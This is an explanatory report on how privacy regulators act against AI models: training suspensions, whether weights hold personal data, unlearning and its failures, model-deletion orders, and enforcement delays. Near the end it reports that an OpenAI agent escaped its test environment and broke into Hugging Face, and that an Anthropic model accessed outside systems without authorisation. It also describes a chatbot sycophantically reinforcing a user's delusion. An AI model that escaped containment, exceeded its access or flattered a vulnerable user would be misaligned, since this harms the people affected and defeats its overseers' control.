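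### Three interruptions to training

In summer 2024, regulators interrupted training on social media posts three times.

| Case | Regulator's step | Time to a halt | What the company conceded | Training afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, EU | Court application, 8 August 2024 | Same day | Never to train on the posts it had processed from 7 May to 1 August | Other posts not covered; inquiry opened in April 2025 |
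| Meta, EU | Talks from March 2024, no order | Pause on 14 June, 12 days before the planned start | Clearer notices, easier objection, more filtering | Began on 27 May 2025 |
| Meta, Brazil | Emergency order, 2 July 2024 | Immediate on paper, unconfirmed on 10 July | Notices, easier opt-out, masked identities | Allowed again from 30 August, for adults' data only |

X had been using its European users' public posts to train Grok for about three months when Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) went to the High Court. The DPC relied on section 134 of the Data Protection Act, which lets it ask for an urgent order to suspend processing. It had never used this power before, according to *The DPC welcomes X's agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024). X agreed to stop before the court had to rule, and made the undertaking permanent 27 days later, on 4 September.

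The undertaking came too late to keep the posts out of training altogether. In remarks published by the Data Protection Commission (2024), the judge said that X had introduced its extra safeguards months after the processing began and that the data was already "being used to train" Grok. The DPC did not mention retraining or deleting a model in either of its announcements, so X gave up further use of one batch of posts but kept whatever Grok had already learned from them. Seven months later, the Data Protection Commission (2025) opened an inquiry into whether X had lawfully trained Grok on Europeans' posts.

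Meta stopped earlier, before it began training on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts. It had told the DPC of its plan in March 2024. noyb complained to Hamburg's regulator on 6 June, and Meta paused eight days later. The UK's ICO had also asked for a pause, according to its *Statement in response to Meta's plans to train generative AI* (2024). Meta complained of a "step backwards for European innovation", Silicon Republic reported.

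The pause lasted 347 days. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) lists what Meta changed in that time. Most changes were at level 2, such as repeated notices and an in-app objection form. Meta also updated its removal of identifying details and its filtering of training data (level 4), and its output filters (level 3). The DPC required a report on how well these measures worked, due in October 2025.

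Opponents tried again to stop Meta's AI training in 2025. On 23 May the Higher Regional Court of Cologne ruled in Meta's favour (summarised in Mondaq's *Use of personal data for AI training does not violate DMA*). Hamburg's regulator had considered an emergency freeze for Germany but dropped the idea on the day training began, because a national halt would not settle a European disagreement (Brandstätter (2025), in *Meta can start AI training in Germany, Hamburg data watchdog says*). Its commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, told Computer Weekly that if even Meta could rely on legitimate interest, many other companies probably could too.

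In Brazil, the ANPD ordered Meta to stop using personal data to train AI six days after the company's new privacy policy took effect, with a fine of 50,000 reais for each day it did not comply, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued preventive measures in ANPD investigation into Meta's privacy policy*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil* explains the ANPD's reasons. People had posted for friends and family, often years earlier, and could not have expected their posts to be used for training. Meta had notified Europeans by email and in its apps but had not notified Brazilians, who needed eight steps to reach the opt-out form.

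Meta asked the ANPD to reconsider and said it could not confirm a full suspension within the five working days allowed. The ANPD upheld the order on 10 July but gave Meta more time. Meta also withdrew its generative AI tools from Brazil that month, including one that made WhatsApp stickers, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Following data protection authority's demand, Meta will inform users*, although the ANPD had not asked it to do so.

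The ANPD lifted the order after 59 days. Meta had promised to notify users at least 30 days before training, to offer an opt-out to people without accounts and to replace identifying details in the data with codes. The ANPD kept the ban on using data from under-18s but did not say how Meta would enforce it. It also left open whether Meta had trained on Brazilians' posts before the order and what would happen to that data.

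None of the three interruptions required a change to a model already in use. They mainly gave people time to object, which matters because a late objection has much less effect. Hamburg's regulator, the HmbBfDI, warned in *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) that an objection made after training had begun would apply only to future training. It also would not cover photographs of the person on a friend's account.

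### Does a trained model contain personal data?

If a model's weights contain personal data, people can ask the company to erase their data from the model itself, and a regulator can order the company to do so. Otherwise, these requests and orders can cover only the training data, the prompts and the answers.

Hamburg's regulator argued for the narrower reading in July 2024, in HmbBfDI's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024). The argument runs as follows:

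1. As tokens, the name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and none of these fragments is about anyone.
2. Training stores only how likely tokens are to follow one another in a given context. It does not store the original sentences.
3. The EU's Court of Justice has treated coded information such as IP addresses and vehicle numbers as personal data because it points to a particular person or their property. Token relationships do not.
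4. Researchers have made models reproduce training data, but this takes expertise, money and usually access to the training data to check the result. The law ignores ways of identifying people that take disproportionate effort or are illegal.

The regulator concluded that storing a language model is not processing personal data, and that unlawful training does not make it unlawful for another organisation to use the model. If a chatbot gives wrong information about a person, that person could still demand correction of the answer, but not of the model.

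The first step is the weakest, because it would apply to almost any digital record. The letters in a medical file are not about anyone either until software puts them together. Hamburg replied that a file or an encrypted message can be restored exactly, while no key can turn a model back into its training data. That is true of the data as a whole, but a model can still reproduce particular passages. Such memorisation increases with the size of the model, the number of times an example appears in training and the length of the prompt, according to *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025).

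The fourth step is also harder to defend now. The law professor Paulina Jo Pesch points out that researchers have extracted training data from all the relevant pre-trained language models, and that a chatbot user may need only a prompt beginning "Who is…" to do the same (Pesch (2025), in *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten*).

In December 2024 the EU's regulators took a joint position at the DPC's request. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) rejects the idea that models trained on personal data are always anonymous and leaves each model to a case-by-case assessment. A model counts as anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person in the training data:

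- that someone could extract the person's data from the model directly;
- that someone could obtain it through prompts, deliberately or by accident.

Regulators must consider every means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to extract personal data from the model. The result therefore depends on who has access, so a model that only a company's employees can use may count as anonymous when the same model, released for download, would not. An output filter can reduce the risk of extraction through prompts but does not prevent direct extraction from downloaded weights. Testing against known attacks helps, but it shows only that the model resists those attacks. The company must document all this, and if the documents do not support its claim of anonymity, the regulator can find a breach of the GDPR on that ground alone.

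The EDPB also says that if a company trained a model unlawfully, a regulator can fine it, limit its data processing, or order it to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If that part cannot be erased separately, the regulator can order the company to erase the whole dataset, the model or both. Any such order must be proportionate to the breach, taking into account the risk to people, the amount of data, whether the measure is technically and financially feasible, and whether the company could fix the problem by retraining.

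Under the opinion, another company that uses an unlawfully trained model may also be at fault if it failed to check how the developer trained the model. But if the developer has truly made the model anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to its operation, even if the training was unlawful.

Hamburg's regulator, HmbBfDI, has since dropped, at least formally, its argument that a model's weights contain nothing to erase. Pesch reports, citing two independent sources, that it abandoned this thesis at the Cologne hearing. In its annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*, the regulator describes the EDPB's opinion as replacing its own paper. It still intends to concentrate on safeguards around the model, such as filters, and considers it almost impossible for a company using a large language model to show that the model was trained lawfully.

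The courts have not settled the matter. The Cologne court let Meta's training proceed, but Pesch criticises it for weighing the interests without discussing what kind of model Meta was training. In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data can be personal for an organisation able to identify the people behind it and not for one that cannot. This is closer to a third view, which the law firm VISCHER had put forward in *Language models with and without personal data* (2024), that the answer depends on who writes the prompts and who sees the output.

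Two copyright rulings from November 2025 disagree on whether a trained model contains copies of its training data. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that an image model was not itself an infringing copy, because it did not store the pictures it was trained on. A week later, in *GEMA v OpenAI*, a Munich court held that song lyrics a model had memorised were present in its weights as copies. Neither court was applying the GDPR, but a privacy regulator that orders a company to erase someone's data from a model can expect the parties to cite both rulings in any appeal.

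### Retraining a model without someone's data

The only sure way to remove a person's data is exact unlearning, which produces a model that has never seen it. The company:

1. finds every training document about the person, including copies and misspellings;
2. deletes them;
3. trains a new model from random starting weights;
4. repeats the fine-tuning and safety tests;
5. replaces the old model wherever it is in use.

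Retraining a model from scratch without the deleted data takes as much computation as the original training. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposes a faster method. The developer splits the training data into separate portions, trains a small model on each and combines their answers. When someone asks for deletion, the developer retrains only the model trained on that person's data. This was 4.63 times as fast as retraining from scratch on a dataset of shopping records, but only 1.36 times as fast on the harder task of recognising images in the ImageNet collection.

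Sharding also saves less retraining as requests accumulate. If *k* people each have data in one random shard out of *S*, the expected number of shards to retrain is *S*(1 − (1 − 1/*S*)^*k*). With 20 shards, one request affects one shard, ten affect about eight, and a hundred affect nearly all 20. A well-known person probably appears in every shard from the start. Splitting the data also makes each model weaker, and much of a large language model's ability comes from training on all the data together.

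### Approximate unlearning

Because retraining is so expensive, most research on language models concerns approximate unlearning, which adjusts a finished model:

1. The developer collects a "forget set" of text to remove and a "retain set" of text the model should still handle well.
2. It measures the model's prediction error, or loss, on both.
3. It trains the model further, so that the loss rises on the forget set and stays low on the retain set. A simple version minimises *L*(retain) − *λL*(forget), where *λ* sets how strongly the model is pushed to forget.
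4. It stops when the model no longer gives the unwanted answers but still performs well on other tasks.

The weakness is in the last step, because a model can stop giving an answer and still retain the information behind it. Similarly, a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it.

Several experiments have tested whether information has been removed from a model by trying to recover it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger tried to remove a set of facts from models, then retrained the models on some of those facts and tested them on the others. The retraining facts gave no clue to the rest, so a model that had forgotten them could only have guessed. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on facts learned in pre-training.

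*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that quantizing a model can recover information it had supposedly unlearned, without any retraining. Quantization stores each weight with fewer digits, and developers routinely use it to run models on cheaper hardware. With unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities, models kept an average of 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge at full precision and 83% after heavy quantization. These methods change the weights only slightly, and rounding can undo the change. For example, if unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.53, both values may round to 0.5.

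Che, Casper and colleagues found in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) that 16 steps of fine-tuning could undo leading unlearning methods. Keeping unwanted material out of the training data worked much better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out text about biological threats, and their models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text.

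These experiments removed books, news, general facts or hazardous science, not details about private individuals. A private person may appear in only a few documents, so there may be less to remove, but also less material for testing whether the removal worked. Fine-tuning and quantization require access to the weights, so they matter most for models that anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama, and much less for models used only through a service such as ChatGPT. But the EDPB's test for anonymity includes direct extraction, and people routinely quantize downloaded models. If quantization brought back someone's personal data, the developer could hardly call the likelihood of extraction insignificant.

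Unlearning can also harm people whose data stays in the model. Pesch, citing 2024 work by Hayes and colleagues, warns that removing one person's data may make the remaining data easier to extract. She disputes developers' claims that removal is impossible, calling it merely laborious, but thinks a filter may sometimes serve the person's interests well enough. She is probably right about hosted chatbots today, because a regulator can test whether a filter works, even one as crude as OpenAI's blocklist.

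Better methods may change this. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee and colleagues first suppressed the unwanted knowledge in a model, then trained a partly reset copy to imitate the model's behaviour. In small-scale tests, the copy resisted attempts to recover the knowledge about as well as a model fully retrained on filtered data, and needed 60% to 80% as much computing. With that much computing still required, the method would suit a yearly batch of removals better than individual requests.

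### Model deletion orders in the United States

The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, has avoided the problem of selective removal by making companies destroy whole models. It first did so in 2019, in its order against Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data. Three later settlements show how the remedy works:

| Company and year | System | What the company had to destroy |
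|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, 2021 | Facial recognition developed partly with photos from its storage app, Ever | Photos from deactivated accounts, face templates made without consent, and models developed with users' photos |
| WW (formerly Weight Watchers) and Kurbo, 2022 | Weight-management app for children | Data collected from under-13s without valid parental consent, and models or algorithms built with it |
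| Rite Aid, 2023 | Facial recognition that flagged suspected shoplifters in its pharmacies | Customers' images, and any data, models or algorithms derived from them |

The FTC used the remedy again in 2024, when it required Avast, a security software company that had sold its users' browsing histories, to delete that data and the algorithms derived from it.

The companies certified the destruction themselves in sworn statements to the FTC, which are stronger than ordinary assurances because a false statement could lead to prosecution. But the orders did not require an outside expert to search the companies' systems for remaining copies, and the public record does not show how many models the companies destroyed. The WW settlement does not identify any particular model.

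The orders were also less disruptive than they might appear, because neither company had to switch off a product that most of its customers depended on. Rite Aid had stopped using facial recognition in 2020. Everalbum had closed its app that year and renamed itself Paravision, and it said it had already released a newer recognition model trained without the app's photos.

A company forced to delete a general-purpose model would lose much more than Everalbum, which had used millions of images to develop a tool with one function. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, and reports that this took 30.84 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips. At an assumed $2 an hour, the computing would cost about $62 million, excluding staff, data, failed experiments and later fine-tuning. Other companies that build products on the model would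 also have to replace it. Because Meta lets people download Llama's weights, an order against Meta could not recall existing copies.

### Can a regulator credibly threaten to delete a large model?

The argument for deletion is that a fine lets the company keep what it gained. A developer that expects a large model to earn billions can treat a fine of a few million as a cost of training. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, made this point about Everalbum in 2021, criticising earlier settlements for letting companies keep algorithms that got much of their value from unlawfully obtained data. If developers believe they could lose the model, they have a reason to check the data before training, when it is easy to remove.

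The argument against threatening to delete a model is that no regulator would do it. Suppose 0.1% of a model's training text came from forum posts that the developer had included unlawfully. Deleting the model would also destroy what it had learned from the other 99.9% and take a service away from millions of people who had done nothing wrong. Under the EDPB's criteria, the developer could point to the cost and the small share of data, and offer filters or a promise to retrain. It would have a good chance of persuading a court, and a developer that expects this defence to succeed will not be deterred. The defence is stronger for larger models, so the remedy weighs most heavily on small companies.

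The cost argument is persuasive against immediate deletion, but less so against deletion with a long deadline, because developers replace their models anyway. OpenAI, for example, retired GPT-4 about two years after releasing it. A regulator could require a company to leave the unlawful data out of its next model, destroy the old one by a fixed date, and use filters in the meantime. The extra cost would mainly be cleaning the data, which OpenAI's training filter suggests is manageable. People would have to wait a year or two for the full remedy, but investigations into large models have usually taken longer.

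Such an order would also have to cover successor models. Developers often start a new model from an old one's weights or train it on the old one's answers, and either method can pass on what the old model learned. The FTC's order against Rite Aid covered models derived "in whole or in part" from the images. If applied to a large language model, the same wording could cover several generations of products, and the regulator would need access to the developer's training records to identify which models were covered.

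## Why decisions take years and some are annulled

An order to change or delete a model has no effect until a regulator finishes its investigation, and a court can still annul it. In the European Union, the rule that determines which national regulator handles a case can cause both delays and annulments. Because of this rule, a court annulled the €15 million fine that Italy's Garante had imposed on OpenAI.

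### The lead authority rule

If a company has no establishment in the EU, meaning a real and stable place of business, every national regulator can act against it on behalf of people in its own country. Once the company has one, the GDPR gives cross-border cases to a single lead authority, an arrangement known as the one-stop shop:

1. A regulator that receives a complaint checks whether the data processing is cross-border, for example because it substantially affects people in several member states.
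2. If so, it passes the complaint to the regulator in the country of the company's main or only EU establishment, which becomes the lead authority.
3. The lead authority investigates, keeps the other regulators informed and sends them a draft decision.
4. The others can object. If the regulators cannot agree, their joint board, the EDPB, settles the dispute with a binding decision.
5. The lead authority adopts the final decision against the company.

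There are three exceptions. A national regulator can handle a case that concerns only its own country, or one that the lead authority declines. It can also take urgent temporary measures on its own territory.

The GDPR does not specify what happens when a company opens its first EU establishment after a case has begun. The EDPB addressed this in 2019 at the request of the French and Swedish regulators. According to the passages of its answer quoted in Tribunale di Roma (2026), the Rome court's judgment on the OpenAI fine, any pending case moves to the new lead authority unless a regulator has already adopted a final decision.

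### The fine against OpenAI

OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. It set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the Garante suspended the chatbot. On 26 January 2024 the Garante opened formal proceedings, and 20 days later Ireland's DPC notified OpenAI that it recognised the subsidiary as the company's EU establishment. The Garante continued anyway. In its decision of 2 November 2024, it found that OpenAI had:

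- failed to notify the Garante of the data breach of 20 March 2023;
- not shown that it had identified a legal basis for training its models before it began processing personal data;
- given people inadequate information in its privacy policy;
- launched ChatGPT without a system for checking users' ages;
- failed to carry out the information campaign that the Garante had ordered in April 2023.

Besides the fine, the Garante ordered a new six-month campaign on radio and television, in newspapers and online. OpenAI had 60 days to submit a plan and, once the Garante approved it, 45 days to start. Neither the fine nor the campaign required OpenAI to change the model or its answers.

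OpenAI appealed on ten grounds, and the appeal automatically suspended the campaign. On 21 March 2025 the court suspended the fine too, provided OpenAI obtained a bank or insurance guarantee for the full €15 million, which it did in May. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the entire decision and cancelled the guarantee. The court's reasoning became public on 28 May, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*.

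### Why the court annulled the decision

The court examined only OpenAI's first ground of appeal, that the Garante no longer had the power to decide the case. The Garante had kept the violations it considered finished, such as the failure to report the data breach, and sent Ireland those it considered ongoing. It argued that the one-stop shop did not apply to violations that had ended before Ireland became the lead authority.

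The Tribunale di Roma rejected this division for several reasons. The EDPB had written that a change of establishment "mainly" raises questions about continuing violations, which implies that it can also affect finished ones. Under the Garante's approach, a court would have to examine the violations before it could tell which regulator had the power to examine them. The approach could also leave one case with several regulators, as had happened here. The Garante argued that the law in force at the time of a violation should apply, but the court replied that only the facts had changed, not the law.

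The court also pointed out that other regulators investigating the same conduct had sent their files to Ireland. It did not order the Garante to pay OpenAI's legal costs, because the questions were new.

The judgment did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR, whether the law applied to the company from the day ChatGPT launched, or whether the fine was too high. It also did not annul the Garante's orders of spring 2023, so it did not undo the changes OpenAI had made to get ChatGPT back online in Italy.

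There was no public sign of an appeal by early December 2026. The Garante received the ruling on 19 March but could not decide whether to appeal until it had seen the court's reasoning, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). In June, PPC Land still described an appeal to Italy's supreme court as possible. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* ends with the annulment, but it could miss an unannounced appeal.

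### A gap in enforcement, or the rules as written?

The legal scholar Theodore Christakis and the lawyer Giulio Monga argue in *Establish, Then Escape* (2026) that the judgment may leave violations from a product's launch beyond any regulator's reach. They reason that a lead authority's power comes from the company's establishment in its country, so they doubt that the DPC can punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had an establishment in Ireland. The clearest example is the data breach, which OpenAI had 72 hours to report. PPC Land points out that this deadline passed before the company had created its Irish subsidiary.

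They also apply the court's reasoning to DeepSeek, which has no EU establishment and which about a dozen European regulators are investigating. If DeepSeek obtained recognition for an EU office a month before one of those regulators issued a fine, that regulator would lose jurisdiction, and so would all the others that had not reached a final decision.

In *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026), the Italian law firm ADVANT Nctm sees the judgment as a straightforward application of the rules and says the case against OpenAI will presumably continue in Ireland. The date of a final decision is also easier to establish than whether a violation has ended. The Garante could have transferred the whole file in the more than eight months between Ireland's recognition of OpenAI's subsidiary and the Garante's decision.

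The court has the better argument about who could finish the case, because the EDPB wrote that "any" pending case should move to the new lead authority. The EDPB also expected that authority to continue the proceedings, which would make little sense if it could not rule on earlier conduct. But the EDPB's opinion is only guidance, and the court did not explain where the DPC would get the power to punish OpenAI for its conduct in 2022 and early 2023. Christakis and Monga suggest that the EU's Court of Justice may have to answer that question.

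For now the gap exists in practice, whatever the law allows. The Cross-Border Data Forum describes the Garante's decision as the only final one in Europe on the launch of generative AI to the public. Its author recalls another regulator saying, shortly after the Italian fine, that its own decision on OpenAI was ready, but no such decision had appeared by March 2026.

Opening an EU office is a poor choice for a company that intends to ignore regulators, because it gives them assets to seize and people to question, neither of which they have in Clearview's case. It is more useful to a company that already plans to do business in Europe and would rather deal with one regulator than 30.

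Courts also annul fines for reasons unrelated to jurisdiction. In the same month as the Rome judgment, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine against Amazon. The court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the GDPR, but found that the regulator had not properly assessed the company's fault. PPC Land, citing figures from Alliance Risk, reports that courts have annulled or are still considering about €2.8 billion of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced since 2018.

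Orders to change a company's practices can stall too. In 2025 the DPC fined TikTok €530 million over its transparency and data transfers and ordered it to suspend the transfers. TikTok appealed, and a court put the suspension on hold during the appeal. In June 2026 Ireland's High Court upheld the DPC's findings of violations but proposed that the DPC reconsider the measures it had imposed, according to *DPC Publishes Annual Report For 2025* (2026), a summary by the law firm Matheson.

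### One access request, 692 days

A Dutch complaint about ChatGPT shows how long even a small case can take. On 17 June 2023 someone asked OpenAI which personal data it had used to train its models, where it had obtained the data and with whom it had shared it. The person found the reply unsatisfactory and complained to the Dutch regulator. The Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025) gives the date of each step that followed:

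| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the request to the complaint | 17 June to 4 October 2023 | 109 |
| Complaint with the Dutch regulator | 4 October 2023 to 2 April 2024 | 181 |
| Complaint with the DPC, before it wrote to OpenAI | 2 April to 25 September 2024 | 176 |
| OpenAI prepares its reply | 25 September to 16 October 2024 | 21 |
| The person objects and OpenAI replies again | 16 October to 4 November 2024 | 19 |
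| The DPC invites further objections, then tells the Dutch regulator that it considers the case resolved | 4 November 2024 to 1 April 2025 | 148 |
| The DPC completes its record | 1 April to 9 May 2025 | 38 |

The case took 583 days from the complaint to the final record. The exchange with OpenAI took only 40 of those days, or about 7%, so most of the delay did not come from a dispute with the company. The complaint spent 357 days with the two regulators before the DPC wrote to OpenAI, though they may have been working on it during that time. Another 148 days passed after OpenAI's last letter, and part of that was time for the complainant to respond.

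The lead authority rule explains part of the wait. The Dutch regulator could have pursued the case itself for the first 134 days after the complaint, because Ireland was not yet the lead authority. Instead, it sent the complaint to Ireland 47 days after the DPC recognised OpenAI's subsidiary.

OpenAI gave the person a copy of the data it held about them and explained how it had used and shared it. It searched its training data for their verified email address and found nothing, but it could not search for every mention of them. It also promised to filter their verified details out of future training and not to train on content from their account. These level 4 changes covered one person and applied only to later models.

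The DPC treated the case as an "amicable resolution" because the person did not respond when it asked whether they were still dissatisfied. They had objected the day after OpenAI's first reply. Their later silence may have meant that they accepted the second reply or had given up.

The DPC closes most cross-border complaints by amicable resolution. In 2025 it closed 208, of which 163 ended this way and six in a formal decision, according to Matheson. The regulator received 45% more new cases than in 2024. It opened three formal inquiries in 2025, none of them concerning OpenAI, and issued final decisions in ten. It finished the year with 87 inquiries open, 53 of them cross-border. At ten decisions a year, it would need more than eight years to clear the backlog, even if it opened no new inquiries.

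### New deadlines from 2027

The EU has adopted a law to speed up cross-border cases. The European Parliament and Council's *Additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2025) sets these main deadlines for complaints:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The regulator that received the complaint sends it to the likely lead authority | 6 weeks from receipt |
| The lead authority confirms its role, or a dispute over it goes to the EDPB | 6 weeks from receipt |
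| The lead authority sends the other regulators a summary of the key issues | 3 months from confirmation |
| The lead authority sends them a draft decision | 15 months from confirmation, plus up to 12 months in exceptionally complex cases |
| The lead authority adopts the decision if nobody objects | 1 month after the period for objections ends |

Simple cases have a 12-month deadline for the draft and do not need the summary. If other regulators object to a draft, the lead authority has three months to revise it or send the dispute to the EDPB.

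A decision remains valid even if the lead authority misses a deadline, but a court must take the delay into account when someone claims that a regulator has failed to handle their complaint. If the lead authority also misses an extended deadline for its draft decision, a regulator that had warned of a need to act can take temporary measures in its own country without proving urgency.

The law came into force on 1 January 2026, according to McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement*. But it covers only complaints lodged and investigations opened after 2 April 2027, as Matheson's *New era for cross-border GDPR enforcement* explains. So it will not speed up the complaints about ChatGPT's false statements already in Ireland, or the DPC's inquiries into Grok.

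The law would have helped the Dutch complainant only a little if it had applied earlier. Its six-week time limit, counted from the day Ireland became the lead authority, would have ended five days before the Dutch regulator sent the complaint. The DPC then closed the case in about 13 months, less than the 15 months the law allows for a draft decision.

Two smaller rules could have saved more time. Under the new law, the lead authority must tell the company about a complaint "without delay", but the DPC first wrote to OpenAI after 176 days. If a company has already put a complaint right, the law's early resolution procedure gives the complainant four weeks to object, and then the lead authority four more to send the other regulators a draft decision closing the case. The DPC took 21 weeks from OpenAI's last letter to tell the Dutch regulator that it considered the complaint resolved.

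The law would not have prevented the annulment of the Italian fine, because it has no rule for a company that opens an EU establishment during a case. It might even have allowed a later decision than the Garante's final one, which came in November 2024. If the Garante had sent the whole file to Ireland in February 2024 and a 15-month limit had started then, the DPC would have had until May 2025 to produce a draft, or May 2026 with an extension.

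It is also unclear when the 15 months would start in a case like the Garante's. The European Parliament and Council set the deadline to run from when the lead authority confirms its role after receiving a complaint, but the Garante opened its investigation of OpenAI without a complaint.

### Decisions about models that no longer run

Under the new law, a complex complaint could take almost 30 months to reach a draft decision even if everyone met their deadlines. That is longer than the roughly two years for which OpenAI offered GPT-4. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-3.5 several months before the Garante issued its fine, and had withdrawn both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 before the Canadian regulators published their findings on them.

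Some investigations are faster. Canada's investigation of Grok ended after about five months, while X and xAI were still offering the image tool, so the privacy commissioner could ask them to suspend it. By the time the GPT-3.5 investigation ended, a request to suspend that model would have achieved nothing.

A decision about a withdrawn model can still cover the weights and training data the company has kept. Removing a model from ChatGPT does not necessarily delete its weights, and OpenAI archives old training data. A regulator that can issue orders could require the company to destroy the weights or the data, or to keep them out of later models. It could also require changes to practices that continue from one model to the next, such as training on users' chats by default.

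The decision can also settle legal questions. If a regulator rules that a company had no legal basis for training on scraped web pages, the company will find it hard to defend training its next model the same way. A fine can take away some of what the company gained, and people seeking compensation can cite the regulator's findings.

A late decision cannot undo the harm from false answers that people have already read, and it does not prove that the current model makes the same mistakes. A regulator could check for them by testing the current model shortly before issuing a decision. It could also word any order to cover whichever model the service runs.

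Regulators can also act before a product is released. According to Matheson, the DPC reviewed ChatGPT Agent, a tool that carries out tasks for its user, and obtained clearer notices before OpenAI launched it in the EU in July 2025. The new notices were only a level 2 change.

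## How far privacy law reaches into model behaviour

The DPC could review ChatGPT Agent before its release because the tool handles its users' personal data. Almost every chatbot and agent does, which suggests that privacy regulators could control how AI models behave in general, even where the harm has little to do with privacy. The argument for this needs five premises:

1. The harmful behaviour involves personal data.
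2. The provider is within the regulator's reach.
3. The regulator can specify the behaviour it wants and test for it.
4. The provider can change the behaviour without withdrawing the model.
5. The change survives the next version of the model.

All five have to hold at once. If each held for 80% of harmful behaviours, independently of the others, all five would hold for only about a third (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

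### Does the behaviour involve personal data?

The GDPR's definition of personal data is broad enough to cover most conversations with a chatbot, and regulators have applied similar definitions to false biographies and deepfakes. Samra, a lawyer at the Canadian firm Gowling WLG, thinks the federal commissioner's findings on Grok have implications beyond sexual images, because they hold companies responsible for misuse they could have foreseen.

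But a system that handles personal data can also cause harm unrelated to that data, so a regulator has to connect the harm to the data. This was easy with Grok, because the harmful image was itself information about the person shown. Three other kinds of harm are harder to connect to personal data.

Suppose a woman with kidney disease asks a chatbot which painkiller she can take, and it recommends one that could damage her kidneys. Her question contains health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly than most personal data. A regulator can ask why the company keeps this data and whether it trains models on it.

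Privacy law applies less clearly to the advice itself. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam paper are the candidate's personal data. By analogy, "your kidneys can tolerate this drug" may be personal data about the woman, and the accuracy principle would then apply. But in *YS and Others* (2014), the same court held that a legal analysis of someone's residence application is not itself personal data, and a company could argue that medical reasoning is similar. Correcting a general statement, such as "this drug is safe for people with kidney disease", would protect the most patients, but privacy law gives a regulator no way to demand that because the statement is not about anyone in particular.

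**Encouragement of delusions.** Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his colleague Anna can read his thoughts, and over several weeks it agrees with him. The claim is false information about Anna, so she could complain if she found out. To protect the man, a regulator could limit how long the company keeps his conversations and whether the chatbot uses them later. That might stop the delusion from building up across conversations, but the chatbot could still agree with him within each one.

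This tendency to agree comes partly from training that rewards answers people like. A privacy regulator can examine that training only where it uses personal data, such as users' ratings. The GDPR also requires fair processing, and a regulator could argue that it is unfair for a company to use a vulnerable person's disclosures to keep them talking. The Garante raised the risk to emotionally fragile people in the Replika case, but did not require the chatbot to treat them differently. Such a requirement would itself create a privacy problem, because the company would have to search users' messages for signs of mental illness.

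In summer 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

If an agent copies records about people, the organisation it entered may have to report a data breach, and a regulator can examine that organisation's security. The regulator can also order anyone who holds the copied records unlawfully to delete them. It is harder to act against the agent's developer. The GDPR places most duties on whoever decides why and how to process the data, and a developer could say that it never decided to process these records. The Canadian reasoning about foreseeable misuse weakens that defence, but it concerned Grok, which was carrying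 out its users' requests, unlike an agent that escapes a test. If the agent takes only source code, privacy law does not apply, although the break-in is just as serious.

Article 58 lets regulators enforce data protection law, not other safety rules. A regulator with one valid data complaint could still try to change unrelated behaviour, for example by suspending a chatbot over its privacy notice and then asking for safer medical advice before lifting the suspension. A company in a hurry might agree, but a court would probably annul a condition with no connection to a data protection breach.

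### Can the regulator obtain a lasting change?

Privacy regulators cannot reach some providers. Clearview has left its European fines unpaid, DeepSeek denied that the GDPR applied to it, and nobody can recall model weights already downloaded. Companies that ignore privacy regulators may also be the ones whose products do the most harm. Even so, most people use models from a few large companies that want European customers. For these companies the second premise is sound, though they can still leave a country instead of changing their models.

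Regulators can easily specify the behaviour they want for some harms, but for others this is very hard. A regulator can order Grok not to undress real people in photographs, then count how often it fails. "Encouraging a delusion" is harder to define, because the same sympathetic reply may comfort one user and mislead another. The harm may also take weeks to develop, so a test with single questions would miss it.

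A regulator could instead test the chatbot with scripted conversations in which a simulated user gradually describes a delusion. Psychiatrists would rate the replies, and the regulator would cap the share of conversations in which the chatbot reinforces the delusion. This could work, but it relies on psychiatric judgement, so a company could reasonably ask why a data protection authority was setting the standard.

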